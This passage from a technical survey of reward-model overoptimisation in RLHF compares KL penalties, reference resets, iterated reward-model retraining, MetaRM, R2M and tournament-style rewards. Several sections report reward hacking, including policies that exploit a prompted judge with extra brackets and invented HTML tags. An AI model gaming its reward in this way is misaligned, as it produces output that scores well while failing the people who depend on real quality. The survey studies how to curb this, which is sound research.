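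Removing the division by the standard deviation without changing β makes the penalty stronger relative to the reward. *Plan-R1* (2025), a study of trajectory planning, notes that rewards between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the division at least doubles them. A β that suited the enlarged rewards can suppress learning without the division. In the late Kyoto group, the effective coefficient would rise about 300-fold. Removing the division in a GRPO comparison therefore also changes the penalty's effective strength, unless β is zero or retuned.

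### Whether the penalty prevents collapse

Researchers disagree about whether a KL penalty protects diversity. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimal policy gives every answer a probability above zero if the reference policy does, and concludes that the policy cannot collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the objective itself makes a collapsed policy optimal. Both use the same exponential formula for the optimal policy. Under that formula, a reward gap of 0.3 at β = 0.01 leaves the lower-scoring answer with a probability above zero, but so small that the answer would practically never be sampled.

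The penalty doesn't cause this collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximising expected reward and describes the KL term as an opposing force that needs careful tuning. The exponential formula supports this, since raising β always brings the optimum closer to the reference policy. But if the reference policy already favours one answer, staying close to it preserves that lack of diversity.

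Researchers also disagree about whether a different penalty would help. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues that researchers have neglected alternatives to the standard KL divergence. GX-Chen and colleagues find that swapping the two policies in the divergence matters less than the size of β, the rewards and the reference probabilities. They instead raise the reward of good answers that the reference policy rarely gives, so that the optimum gives all good answers equal probability. This method still requires someone to decide which answers count as good. They report that it increases diversity without lowering quality in language models and in models that design molecules.

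*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* instead divides each answer's reward by its probability, which makes the final probabilities proportional to rewards. Scores of 0.85 and 0.80 would then give odds of 1.06 to 1, so a spurious gap of 0.05 would do little harm. But bad answers would also keep some probability, almost 10% for the worst answer in the earlier example with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2.

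### Experiments that vary the penalty

In their 2022 simulation, Gao and colleagues tested several values of β with a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold score depended only on the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, not on β. A stronger penalty made the gold score level off earlier, with much the same effect as stopping the run early.

The idealised theory predicts this because, without a penalty, the update passes at time $1/\beta$ through exactly the policy that is optimal under a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$. The penalty therefore changes where training stops but not the path it takes. Gao and colleagues warned that their result could be sensitive to other training settings.

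Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained reward models on preference data with 25% of the labels wrong. With a single reward model, eliminating overoptimisation required a KL penalty coefficient (β) of 0.2, which greatly lowered the final gold score. With five reward models and a rule that lowered the score of answers the models scored differently, a β of 0.01 was enough and performance barely fell. A large β suppresses all small reward differences, while the ensemble mainly suppresses those that depend on which reward model scores the answers.

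More recent results suggest that how useful a KL penalty is depends on how exploitable the reward is. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models with and without a KL penalty. They used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so β kept its usual meaning.

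| Task and reward | Parameters | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, trained reward model | 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| Instructions, trained reward model | 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| Instructions, trained reward model | 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |
| Mathematics, rule-based checker | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
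| Mathematics, rule-based checker | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Mathematics, prompted judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Mathematics, prompted judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

The instruction figures are win rates against reference answers, and the mathematics figures are accuracies. The KL penalty helped with every learned or prompted reward, but not with the rule-based checker. Without a penalty, policies trained on the judge's scores learned to exploit it with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. These results fit the trend towards dropping the KL term for reasoning models, whose rewards usually come from checkers, but they are a reason to keep the term when a reward model does the scoring.

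Ackermann and colleagues' own method, gradient regularisation, penalises large policy gradients instead of distance from the reference policy. It did better than the KL penalty in every row of the table, reaching 59.2% with the 3-billion-parameter model. If true quality changes smoothly, two very similar answers can't differ much in quality, so a large gap between their scores must be mostly error. According to the theory behind the method, policies at flat maxima of the reward produce fewer pairs of similar answers with large score gaps.

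The smoothness assumption can fail, for example when two algebra solutions differ only by a minus sign. The theory also assumes continuous actions rather than text, and it doesn't protect against a reward model that is wrong by the same amount across a whole region of similar answers.

### Resetting the reference policy

A fixed reference policy can eventually stop a run from improving. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that the KL term can come to dominate the loss and shrink the updates. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives this as the reason standard training with checkable rewards stalls after a few hundred steps. The remedy in *Scaling Up RL* is to periodically replace the reference policy with a recent copy of the policy being trained and restart the optimiser.

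Resetting the reference policy to the current policy brings the KL penalty to zero, so the remaining score gaps regain their full influence. If each stage between resets reaches its optimum, a score gap of $d$ between two answers multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one by $e^{d/\beta}$ per stage. After $i$ stages, the result is the same as training with a fixed reference policy and a coefficient of $\beta/i$. At $\beta = 0.05$, a spurious gap of 0.05 multiplies the odds by 2.7 after one stage and by 148 after five.

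In practice, resets did better than a weaker penalty. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and judged them with a gold reward model. For a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, no fixed β matched the gold score achieved with resets. Resets raised that model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1% and two other models' win rates by 8 and 16 points, but a fourth model stayed at about 82%. On the instruction-following task in the table, resets were slightly better than a fixed penalty for the smallest model and slightly worse for the other two.

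Since the optimum is the same in theory, the benefit must come from the path that training takes. Ackermann and colleagues found that late in each stage, the gradient shrank and the reward model's Bradley-Terry loss on the policy's current answers fell. They interpret this as better reward model accuracy. A falling loss is weaker evidence of accuracy than a direct count of correctly ordered pairs, because the loss also falls when a reward model that misorders pairs by large margins starts giving the answers more similar scores.

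Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, give an explanation that doesn't involve reward errors. They construct a problem in which the starting model gives the best answer at least one time in six. Even without sampling error, ordinary policy gradient training first makes that answer exponentially rare while the average reward keeps rising, then takes exponentially many steps to recover it. This can happen because the ordinary gradient favours answers that are already common.

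A fixed KL penalty doesn't stop the best answer from almost disappearing during training. For the policy to get within $\varepsilon$ of the highest possible reward, the penalty coefficient β has to be of order $\varepsilon$ or smaller, and a penalty that weak has little effect until the best answer is already very rare. Resetting the reference policy between stages allows a much stronger penalty in each stage, which keeps the best answer common enough to learn from. In Huang and colleagues' simulation, resetting every 100 steps avoided the long plateau, but the simulation used exact rewards. With an imperfect reward model, the same procedure would keep the highest-scoring answer common, whether or not it was the best one.

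## Retraining the reward model on the policy's newer answers

A KL penalty keeps the policy close to the answers that the reward model learned from. Developers can also collect human preferences on the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model on them. This directly addresses distribution shift, but it helps less with convergence, because the latest answers are the hardest for people to tell apart.

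### The cycle and its history

In each round, developers sample pairs of answers from the latest policy and ask annotators which answer in each pair is better. They retrain the reward model on these preferences and run reinforcement learning on its scores. The resulting policy then writes the answers for the next round. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains why a single round isn't enough. The first reward model is trained only on the initial model's answers, most of which deserve low scores, so its scores for very good answers can diverge from human preferences. The survey calls the cycle effective but expensive and slow.

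Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, called this cycle "iterated online RLHF". They collected preferences on several snapshots of the policy at once, taken from different points in training and different rounds, so annotators saw a wider range of answers than the latest policy alone would have given. Crowdworkers preferred the new policies to one trained on a fixed dataset, but the new policies' training also used about 20% more data, better settings and a reward model that could read longer texts. Bai and colleagues therefore compared two further runs, and crowdworkers again preferred the policy trained on a mixture that included online data.

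Meta used the same cycle for its chat models, collecting new preference data every week (*Llama 2*, 2023). *RLHF Workflow* (2024) says that both projects showed the cycle significantly improves a model, but that neither fully released its data and training details.

### Human labels on close pairs

Meta's annotators also recorded how strongly they preferred the answer they chose, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better" or unsure. *Llama 2* reports that the reward models were most accurate on the "significantly better" pairs and gradually less accurate as the answers became more similar.

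Some of that fall may come from errors in the labels. If annotators pick the better answer in only 60% of close pairs, a reward model that always ranks those pairs correctly will match only 60% of the labels. Accuracy on close pairs therefore understates how well a reward model ranks them, by an amount that depends on how often annotators disagree.

As a policy converges, more of its answer pairs should fall into the "negligibly better" category. These pairs are the most relevant to the next round of training, but each label on them gives little information about which answer is better. Under the Bradley-Terry model, as calculated earlier, identifying the better answer takes about a hundred times as many labels when the reward gap is 0.1 as when it is 1.

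Collecting several labels per pair helps separate real differences from ties, but a handful is not enough. If four annotators choose at random between two equally good Kyoto plans, they split evenly only 37.5% of the time and all agree 12.5% of the time. With a fixed budget, collecting four labels per pair instead of one also cuts the number of pairs to a quarter.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested whether such labels can improve a reward model. They used MultiPref, a dataset in which four crowdworkers judged every pair, and trained the reward model to score the two answers further apart when the crowdworkers agreed more. This raised its score on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points over ordinary Bradley-Terry training, and it matched the ordinary method with about 30% fewer pairs. Using annotators' own ratings of a preference as "slight" or "clear" raised the score by only 0.6 points, which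 could easily be chance. Response times didn't help, perhaps because annotators also had to fill in other ratings and justifications.

At least in this dataset, agreement among annotators is therefore a better guide to the size of a difference than asking them how large it is. But the benefit depends on agreement varying from pair to pair. If nearly every pair in a late batch is close, differences in agreement among four annotators will mostly be due to chance.

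Letting annotators declare a tie addresses the opposite error, in which the reward model scores equally good answers differently. A tie can enter the Bradley-Terry loss as half a preference in each direction, which pulls the two scores together. Forced choices between equally good answers have the same effect on average, but each label pushes the scores apart in a random direction. Kaufmann and colleagues discard ties, though they suggest future versions could treat them as signs of a small difference. Meta's lowest category combines "negligibly better" with "unsure", so it doesn't distinguish a small real difference from doubt about whether there is one.

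### Which answers to compare

Developers can also pair new answers with older ones, which makes the comparisons easier but is an inefficient way to rank the new answers against each other. Suppose two late plans differ by 0.1 in true reward, and annotators compare each with the same older plan. The better late plan should beat the older plan slightly more often, but detecting this takes at least four times as many labels as comparing the two late plans directly. If the older plan's true reward is lower by about 2, it takes more than nine times as many.

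Older answers are more useful for finding faults that all the new answers share. If every late plan includes the closed museum, comparing the late plans with each other cannot reveal the mistake, but comparing them with an older plan that omits it can. A reward model's failure to penalise the museum does not affect how it ranks the late plans, because they all include the museum, but it also leaves the policy with no incentive to remove it. If developers restart training from an earlier checkpoint, the policy may learn the same fault again.

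In *Just Say What You Want*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) make the two answers in each preference pair closer in quality as training goes on. They use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They instruct the policy to write one answer that would earn 10 out of 10 and another that would earn a lower score, then label the first as better. The lower score is 3 in the first round, 5 in the second and 9 in the third, because they expect a policy to stop learning from easy pairs.

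Xu and colleagues avoid scoring the answers because small models judge poorly. When a 7-billion-parameter model graded answers to about 60,000 prompts, it gave more than 80% of them 4 out of 5. But without scoring, nobody checks whether the answer written for a 10 is really better than the one written for a 9. Xu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, answers written for a 10 are better on average, but the order could still be wrong in any one pair. If the averages differ by 0.2 and each kind of answer varies with a standard deviation of 1, only about 56% of the labels would be correct. Narrowing the gap between the two kinds of answer gives the policy more relevant pairs, but also more wrong labels.

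### Four rounds in a simulation

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the most systematic test of the cycle. Like Gao and colleagues, they replaced human annotators with a gold reward model. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 410 million, and the reward models trained on the gold model's labels had 70 million or 160 million.

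In each of the four rounds, Wolf and colleagues collected preferences on 1,000 instructions, trained a new reward model and then ran 6,000 steps of PPO. The KL coefficient was 0.0001, too low to do much to stop the policy from exploiting the reward model. They repeated most configurations with eight random seeds and tested three design choices.

| Choice | Options | Result after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
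| Preference data | Latest round only; a fixed-size sample from all rounds; all rounds combined | Combining all rounds gave the highest gold scores |
| Reward model | Latest only; mean score of all rounds' models; lowest of their scores; average of their parameters | Little difference among the small models, but combining scores helped more with larger ones |
| Policy's starting point | Checkpoint from before reinforcement learning; latest policy; a blend of earlier parameters | The original checkpoint was the most robust |

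In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the policy's KL divergence from the original checkpoint passed about 200, and ended below zero. After four rounds, every method of combining the data kept the gold score positive, even at high divergence. Most methods gained little after the third round, and slight overoptimisation remained.

Combining all the data helped most clearly at divergences between 50 and 200. By the fourth round, this method had four times as many labels as the others, and Gao and colleagues had found that more data reduces overoptimisation. The fixed-size sample drew on the same variety of answers without the extra labels, and it did only slightly better than using the latest round alone. So most of the advantage seems to come from the number of labels.

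Keeping old labels also makes sense when the policy restarts from the original checkpoint in every round. The policy then produces varied answers again early in training, and the reward model must rank answers from every stage. Labels from only the latest policy mainly cover the end of training.

Continuing from the latest policy worked much worse than restarting from the original checkpoint. Policies that continued overoptimised again in the second round, and their mean gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. With data sampled the same way, policies that restarted improved every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy after prolonged training, which left the continued policies with too little variety to learn from a better reward model. Blending the latest policy's parameters with those of its starting point gave steady gains on average, but didn't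 recover the runs that had overoptimised most. Retraining the reward model can therefore fail to help a policy that has already converged on bad answers.

The larger reward models did better throughout. When the reward models had 160 million parameters, using the mean or the lowest score across the models from all rounds worked almost as well as combining the data. This avoids retraining on a growing dataset, but several reward models must score every answer.

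Repeated retraining may never settle on a fixed reward model. Wolf and colleagues borrow the idea of a performatively stable model, which here means a reward model that would stay the same if developers trained a policy on its scores and then retrained it on that policy's answers. Existing theory guarantees that repeated retraining reaches such a model only if small changes to the reward model cause small changes to the policy's answers. Reinforcement learning generally breaks this condition. For example, with β at 0.0001 in the previous section's exponential formula, changing the score gap between two answers by 0.001 changes their relative odds under the optimal policy by a factor of about 22,000.

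The study also leaves resolution largely untested. Besides average scores, it compares the distributions of the reward model's scores and the gold scores, after putting both on the same scale. These distributions grew more alike over the rounds, but that is weak evidence of correct ranking, because a reward model could match the gold distribution exactly while giving the high scores to the wrong answers. The rising gold scores are better evidence that the rankings improved, although they don't show how well the reward model ordered near-duplicates.

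Late rounds would probably be harder with human labels than in the simulation. The gold model almost never gives two answers the same score, and it scores close pairs consistently, whereas people get tired and change their minds. Small reward models may also miss differences that larger ones would detect, so the diminishing gains after three rounds here don't show that a large model with human annotators would reach the same limit.

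### Widening the gaps with MetaRM

New labels are the costly part of the cycle, so several methods try to adapt the reward model without them. Dou and colleagues, whose measurements of shrinking score gaps appeared earlier, propose MetaRM. It needs new answers from the latest policy but only the original preference labels. Each update has two steps:

$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\,\nabla J(\theta)$$

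$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\,\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta')$$

Here $\theta$ is the reward model's parameters, $J$ grows with the score gaps between new answers to the same prompt, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss on the old pairs. The first step makes a temporary copy of the reward model with wider gaps. The second step finds the change that would make this copy fit the old preferences better and applies it to the original parameters.

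Dou and colleagues argue that this makes the reward model learn more from old pairs that also help to separate the new answers, which could restore the correct order in some cases. For example, if the old pairs teach the reward model to value plans that fit the budget, and the late Kyoto plans still differ in how well they fit it, learning more from those pairs would separate the late plans in the right order.

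But the first step assumes the current order is correct. In the earlier example with four plans, the reward model scored plan C at 0.86 and plan B at 0.84, although B was better. The first step would raise C further above B. It also pushes hardest on the closest scores. Even when its two answers are equally good, a pair with a gap near zero gets more than five times the push of a pair with a gap of 3. Only the old preferences can correct these errors, and they may not cover the remaining differences.

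The rule doesn't directly keep the widened gaps either. If training continued until the temporary copy fitted the old pairs as well as possible, the saved parameters would be one step behind that copy and would give slightly narrower gaps on the new answers. In practice, Dou and colleagues make only one pass through the data and do find wider gaps afterwards.

After each of several rounds of MetaRM and PPO, human evaluators compared the policy with the model from before reinforcement learning. The table gives wins and losses on 100 prompts; the rest were ties.

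| Round | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 to 20 | 44 to 17 | 54 to 30 |
| 2 | 63 to 9 | 65 to 8 | 57 to 31 |
| 3 | 72 to 6 | 69 to 2 | 63 to 22 |
| 4 | 68 to 5 | 65 to 12 | 77 to 16 |
| 5 | not run | not run | 69 to 19 |

The gains over the first few rounds are too large to be chance. The win rate fell in the last round of every task, and Dou and colleagues conclude that the method has an upper limit. The falls were only four to eight wins out of 100, though, which could be chance in any one task. The best MetaRM policies also beat ordinary PPO, by 58 to 18 on harmlessness, 67 to 5 on helpfulness and 54 to 27 on summaries, and their answers were slightly more varied than PPO's.

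These comparisons show that the whole procedure works, but not that the widening step is responsible, because the baselines don't include an ordinary reward model retrained over the same number of rounds. Accuracy on held-out old preferences was about the same with MetaRM as with ordinary training, so MetaRM still ranked the old answers about as well while spreading out the scores of the new ones. Whether it ranked the new answers more accurately has not been measured.

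### Reweighting the old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues correct for distribution shift by changing how much each old comparison counts. Their method, off-policy corrected reward modelling, multiplies the loss on each old pair by

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y_c\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{now}}(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_c\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{start}}(y_r\mid x)}$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen answer, $y_r$ is the rejected one, and the two policies are the current one and the one that wrote the pair. If the current policy is four times as likely to write the chosen answer and half as likely to write the rejected one, the pair counts double. The old dataset then behaves, on average, like a sample of pairs from the current policy.

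This correction, unlike MetaRM's first step, relies on human judgements of which answer is better. With enough data, the retrained reward model approaches the best fit to human preferences on the current policy's answers. But the error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight and shrinks only with the square root of the number of pairs, so if the largest weight rises tenfold, it takes about a hundred times as many pairs to keep the sampling part of the bound the same. Reweighting also can't supply comparisons of answers that the starting policy almost never wrote.

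Each weight is a product of one ratio per token, so long answers make the weights extreme. If the current policy is 10% less likely to write each token in two 50-token summaries, the pair's weight is about 0.00003. In their language model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues therefore flatten the weights by raising them to the power 0.001, which turns 0.00003 into 0.99. Even a pair that has become 10⁴³ times less likely still gets a weight of about 0.9, so the correction in these experiments is far weaker than the one in the theory.

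The method still improved the policies. After three stages, a 1-billion-parameter model's summaries beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time according to a gold reward model, compared with 62.9% for PPO. For a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the win rate was 79.8%, compared with 64.9% for GRPO. Gains on a chatbot task were smaller, at 3 to 4 percentage points.

Much of this improvement probably comes from another part of the method, which resets the KL penalty's reference policy at the start of each stage. With one run each, ordinary PPO reached a win rate of 59.6%, resetting the reference without changing the reward model reached 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The corrected reward model added about 4 points, while results varied by 2 to 3 points between seeds. In another set of runs, PPO reached 64.4%, and the method reached 74.3% with a reweighting power of 0.001 and 72.2%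 with a much stronger reweighting power of 0.03.

The direct evidence that reweighting restores the correct order comes from the toy task described earlier, where Ackermann and colleagues didn't flatten the weights and could check the ranking against a formula. In language models, the higher win rates are consistent with better ranking, but the reference reset explains most of the increase.

### Reading the policy's hidden states with R2M

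Huang and colleagues' R2M (Real-Time Aligned Reward Model) feeds the policy's hidden states for each answer into the reward model. A small attention module combines them with the reward model's own representation, and a scoring layer turns the result into a reward. After every policy update, R2M retrains only the attention module and the scoring layer, which keeps the compute needed for continual updates manageable.

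R2M takes the labels for this retraining from its own scores. In each group, it treats the highest-scoring answer as the winner and the lowest-scoring one as the loser, then applies the Bradley-Terry loss, which pushes their scores further apart. If the lowest-scoring answer is actually the best, the retraining makes the error larger.

A second loss is supposed to counteract near-identical scores. It standardises the group's scores and turns them into probabilities:

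$$z_j = \frac{r_j - \bar r}{\sigma}, \qquad p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

R2M then minimises the entropy of these probabilities, which concentrates them on fewer answers. But dividing by $\sigma$ removes the size of the gaps, as in GRPO, so the loss is the same for the widely spread early group of Kyoto plans and the nearly tied late one. Minimising it can make one answer's score stand out from the rest, but the loss can't be used to tell when a whole group is nearly tied.

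Huang and colleagues argue that this loss amplifies only real differences in quality, because its gradient is zero when all scores are equal and random noise averages out over many answers. But the loss also amplifies consistent errors, which don't average out. In the earlier example, plans with a greeting score slightly too high, so they will keep winning, and R2M will learn to prefer greetings more strongly.

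Despite this risk, R2M ranked ordinary pairs better after training. On 1,024 held-out pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset, the original reward model was 72.3% accurate. Adding the untrained attention module lowered accuracy to 68–69%, and training then raised it to 77.4% with one policy and 78.6% with another. Wider gaps alone can't raise accuracy, so R2M must have corrected the order of some pairs. But these pairs came from a fixed dataset, so the improvement may not extend to a converged policy's answers.

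Experiments that removed parts of the method suggest that the hidden states matter more than the self-made labels. The figures below are for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy on AlpacaEval 2.0, with win rates adjusted for length.

| Reward model during RLOO training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 28.4% |
| Scoring layer retrained on its own labels, no hidden states | 31.0% |
| R2M with random noise in place of hidden states | 25.4% |
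| R2M without the entropy loss | 32.3% |
| Full R2M | 34.5% |

Retraining on self-made labels without hidden states helped a little here but lowered the summarisation win rate from 75.3% to 66.9%. Full R2M raised it to 81.6%. Ackermann and colleagues also tested an older method that retrains the reward model on synthetic labels for the policy's new answers. It did worse than ordinary PPO in three of four comparisons.

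The hidden states might help because they track changes in the policy, as Huang and colleagues propose, or because they give the reward model a second language model's representation of the answer. Testing R2M with hidden states from a frozen copy of the starting policy would help separate these explanations. The hidden states may be least useful for near-duplicates. Two plans that differ only in which museum they include could have almost the same hidden states, which would give R2M little new information for ranking them.

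## Scoring by comparison, finer rubrics and merged ties

Developers can also change how they turn judgements into rewards, without collecting new preference labels. They can have a judge compare the answers in a group, give the judge more detailed criteria, or treat close scores as ties. The first two are meant to reveal differences that scoring each answer separately misses. Treating close scores as ties removes score gaps that may not reflect real differences between answers.

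### Win rates as rewards

*Pref-GRPO*, the image-generation method that blames overoptimisation on an "illusory advantage", replaces scores with win rates. A reward model that compares two images at a time looks at every pair in a group of $G$, and each image's reward is the share of comparisons it wins:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbb{1}(y_i \succ y_j)$$

GRPO then standardises these win rates as it would standardise scores. Wang and colleagues argue that a model is more reliable at picking the better of two similar images than at giving each a well-calibrated score. They report gains of 5.84% overall on their own benchmark and about 12% on its text-rendering and logical-reasoning parts.

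They also list the larger spread of win rates as a benefit, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the spread itself has no effect. Suppose a judge compares the four late Kyoto plans, which scored between 0.842 and 0.851, and ranks them in the same order as their scores. Their win rates are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, with a standard deviation of 0.37 instead of 0.0034. The advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, the same as from the scores. Win rates therefore help only if the comparisons produce a better order or if the scores were unevenly spaced. In a group of eight, one answer with an unusually high score can get an advantage of +2.65, while first place in a full ranking gets +1.53. Win rates therefore give some protection against answers that get inflated scores by exploiting the reward model.

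Comparing every pair is expensive. A group of eight needs 28 comparisons and a group of 16 needs 120.

### ArenaRL's seeded tournament

*ArenaRL* reduces the number of comparisons with a knockout tournament. The policy first generates an anchor answer by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. The judge compares the anchor with each of the other answers, and the results determine the seeding. The knockout then pairs the highest seed with the lowest, so two strong answers are unlikely to meet in the first round. Answers eliminated later rank higher, and average scores from earlier matches break ties between answers eliminated in the same round. For a group of $N$, the seeding and the knockout take $N-1$ comparisons each, or $2N-2$ in total. An answer's reward falls in equal steps from 1 for first place to 0 for last.

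Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with five formats and groups of eight. They tested it on Open-Travel, a set of 250 travel-planning requests, and measured how often its output beat a strong commercial model's.

| Format | Comparisons for eight answers | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | none | 16.4% |
| Anchor comparisons only | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system | 12 | 28.3% |
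| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
| Full round-robin | 28 | 32.9% |

The seeded knockout did almost as well as the full round-robin with half the comparisons. The table compares trained policies, so it doesn't show how often the two formats ranked the same answers alike. Differences on individual tasks also cancel out in the averages. The knockout had a lower win rate than the round-robin on route planning (16.9% vs. 23.3%) but a higher one on local search (69.9% vs. 66.3%). Each of these tasks had only 50 test requests, so chance could explain differences of this size.

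A single mistake by the judge can also eliminate the best plan from a knockout. If a judge picks the better of two close plans 70% of the time, the best of eight plans wins all three rounds only 34% of the time. Zhang and colleagues run their judge on each pair in both orders and add the two sets of scores. This removes a preference for whichever answer comes first but doubles the number of judge calls.

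In the best-known result, which used groups of 16, ArenaRL's win rate on Open-Travel was 41.8%, compared with 16.4% for GRPO. ArenaRL's judge read each answer's reasoning and tool calls as well as the final plan, while GRPO's judge read only the final plan, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of ranking. The evaluation also scored the reasoning, which only ArenaRL's training had taken into account. Qwen3-Max, the training judge, was also one of the two evaluation judges. To isolate the effect of ranking, Zhang and colleagues would have needed a GRPO run whose judge scored the reasoning and the plan together.

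On research reports, ArenaRL's win rate was 64.3% and GRPO's was 25.2%. These rates cover only valid answers, which the ArenaRL model produced 99% of the time and the GRPO model 17% of the time. Much of the improvement was in finishing the task, which has little to do with telling similar answers apart.

### Tournaments with a matched baseline

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, make a cleaner comparison. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write research reports and varied only how judgements were converted into rewards, keeping the training data, group size, judge and number of steps the same. In their tournament, the judge sees two or four reports at a time and picks half of them as winners. Winners get a point and go on to the next round. They run the tournament between one and eight times, with a fresh draw each time. Each report's reward is its total points,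 rescaled so that the best report in the group gets 1 and the worst gets 0.

| Reward | After one pass through the data | After two |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, one overall score per report | 38.6 | 32.1 |
| GRPO, separate scores for each criterion | 42.8 | 41.2 |
| GDPO, separate scores for each criterion | 40.6 | 50.7 |
| Win rate over all pairs | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Tournament, average of ten settings | 47.1 | 51.8 |
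| Tournament, best of ten settings | 52.3 | 55.1 |

The figures are scores on Deep Research Bench, where the model began at 32.1. Both comparison methods beat GRPO with ordinary scores. With one overall score per report, the model lost in the second pass everything it had gained in the first. GDPO standardises the scores for each criterion separately and compares no reports, but at least in this experiment, it had caught up with full pairwise comparison by the end.

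Yang and colleagues report that their best setting beat pairwise comparison by 4.5 points, but the average setting was ahead by only about 1 point. Results after two passes ranged from 46.0 to 55.1 with no clear pattern, and the best setting after one pass was not the best after two. Each result comes from a single run, so picking the highest of ten probably exaggerates the benefit. The same model was the judge in both training and testing.

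Tournaments can take longer than separate scoring even when they use fewer judge calls. For eight reports, a tournament needs seven calls per prompt, one fewer than scoring each report separately, yet training took 60 hours instead of 11. With all pairs compared, it took 89 hours. Each comparison requires the judge to read several long reports, and each tournament round has to wait for the previous one to finish.

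### Ranking answers that are equally good

The main objection to these methods is that ranks have the same spread whether the answers differ greatly or not at all. If a judge has to rank eight equally good plans, the one ranked first still gets an advantage of +1.53, as large as if it were far better than the rest. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can turn small score gaps into large advantages, but a forced ranking exaggerates small gaps before the division. Switching to an update rule without the division, such as Dr. GRPO, therefore no longer helps.

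Ranking can do harm even when a group contains one clear difference. Suppose seven plans are equally good and the eighth goes far over budget. Accurate scores would give the bad plan an advantage of −2.65 and the others +0.38 each. A forced ranking gives the bad plan −1.53 but assigns the seven good plans different advantages at random, from +1.53 down to −1.09. The lowest-ranked good plan therefore receives almost three quarters of the bad plan's penalty, and two thirds of the group's total squared advantage is noise.

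A small but consistent error is worse. In the earlier example, a greeting earns an otherwise equal plan an extra 0.003. If four of the eight plans open with a greeting, and the judge always prefers a plan with a greeting to one without but otherwise chooses at random, plans with a greeting win 79% of their comparisons and the others win 21%, so a score gap of 0.003 becomes a reward gap of 0.57. Win rates are robust to small biases, as Wang and colleagues describe them, only while real differences in quality are large enough to decide most comparisons.

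*ArenaFlow* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) keeps ArenaRL's conversion of ranks into rewards and adds extra credit for the steps that the judge considers decisive in a winning answer. The most credited step gets twice the normal advantage. This could help the policy learn which steps matter if the answers really differ, but if they don't, the winner is random and its steps still get the largest updates.

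#### Allowing ties

The simplest reply to the objection is to let the judge declare ties. In *Prioritizing the Best*, Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026) trained a model to answer questions about images. A program checked the final answers, then a judge read all the correct solutions to a question together and sorted them into tiers. Each solution earned one point for every correct solution in a lower tier and half a point for every other solution in its own tier. They divided this score by the number of other correct solutions and subtracted the group's average to get the ranking reward. If the judge puts every correct solution in the same tier, each gets a ranking reward of zero.

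Applied to the group with one over-budget plan, these rules would give the seven good plans +0.38 each and the bad one −2.65, the same as accurate scores. This works only if the judge identifies ties correctly. If all eight plans are equal but the judge ties seven and places the eighth above them by chance, that plan gets +2.65, more than it would get for coming first in a forced ranking.

To test stability, Jia and colleagues took eight answers to each of 500 questions and assigned rewards four times. The average variance of an answer's reward was 0.026 when the judge scored answers separately and 0.016 when it ranked them together. Ranking therefore gave more repeatable rewards, but not necessarily more accurate ones. A judge that always declared a tie would have a variance of zero. The ranking reward is also always zero for wrong answers, so including them in the average would lower it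 even if the judging were no better. Jia and colleagues don't report how much the rewards differ between answers, which would be a more useful comparison for these variances.

The training results are better evidence. Jia and colleagues measured the share of answers that were both correct and consistent with the model's own reasoning. It was 47.4% when training used only the answer checker, 52.3% with separate judge scores added, and 54.7% with joint ranking. How ranks were converted into rewards mattered little, as four formulas gave results between 53.2% and 54.7%.

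#### Repeating the judgements

Repeating a comparison helps when there is a real difference in quality. If a judge picks the better of two plans 60% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority vote over nine comparisons is right 73% of the time, and a majority vote over 25 is right 85% of the time.

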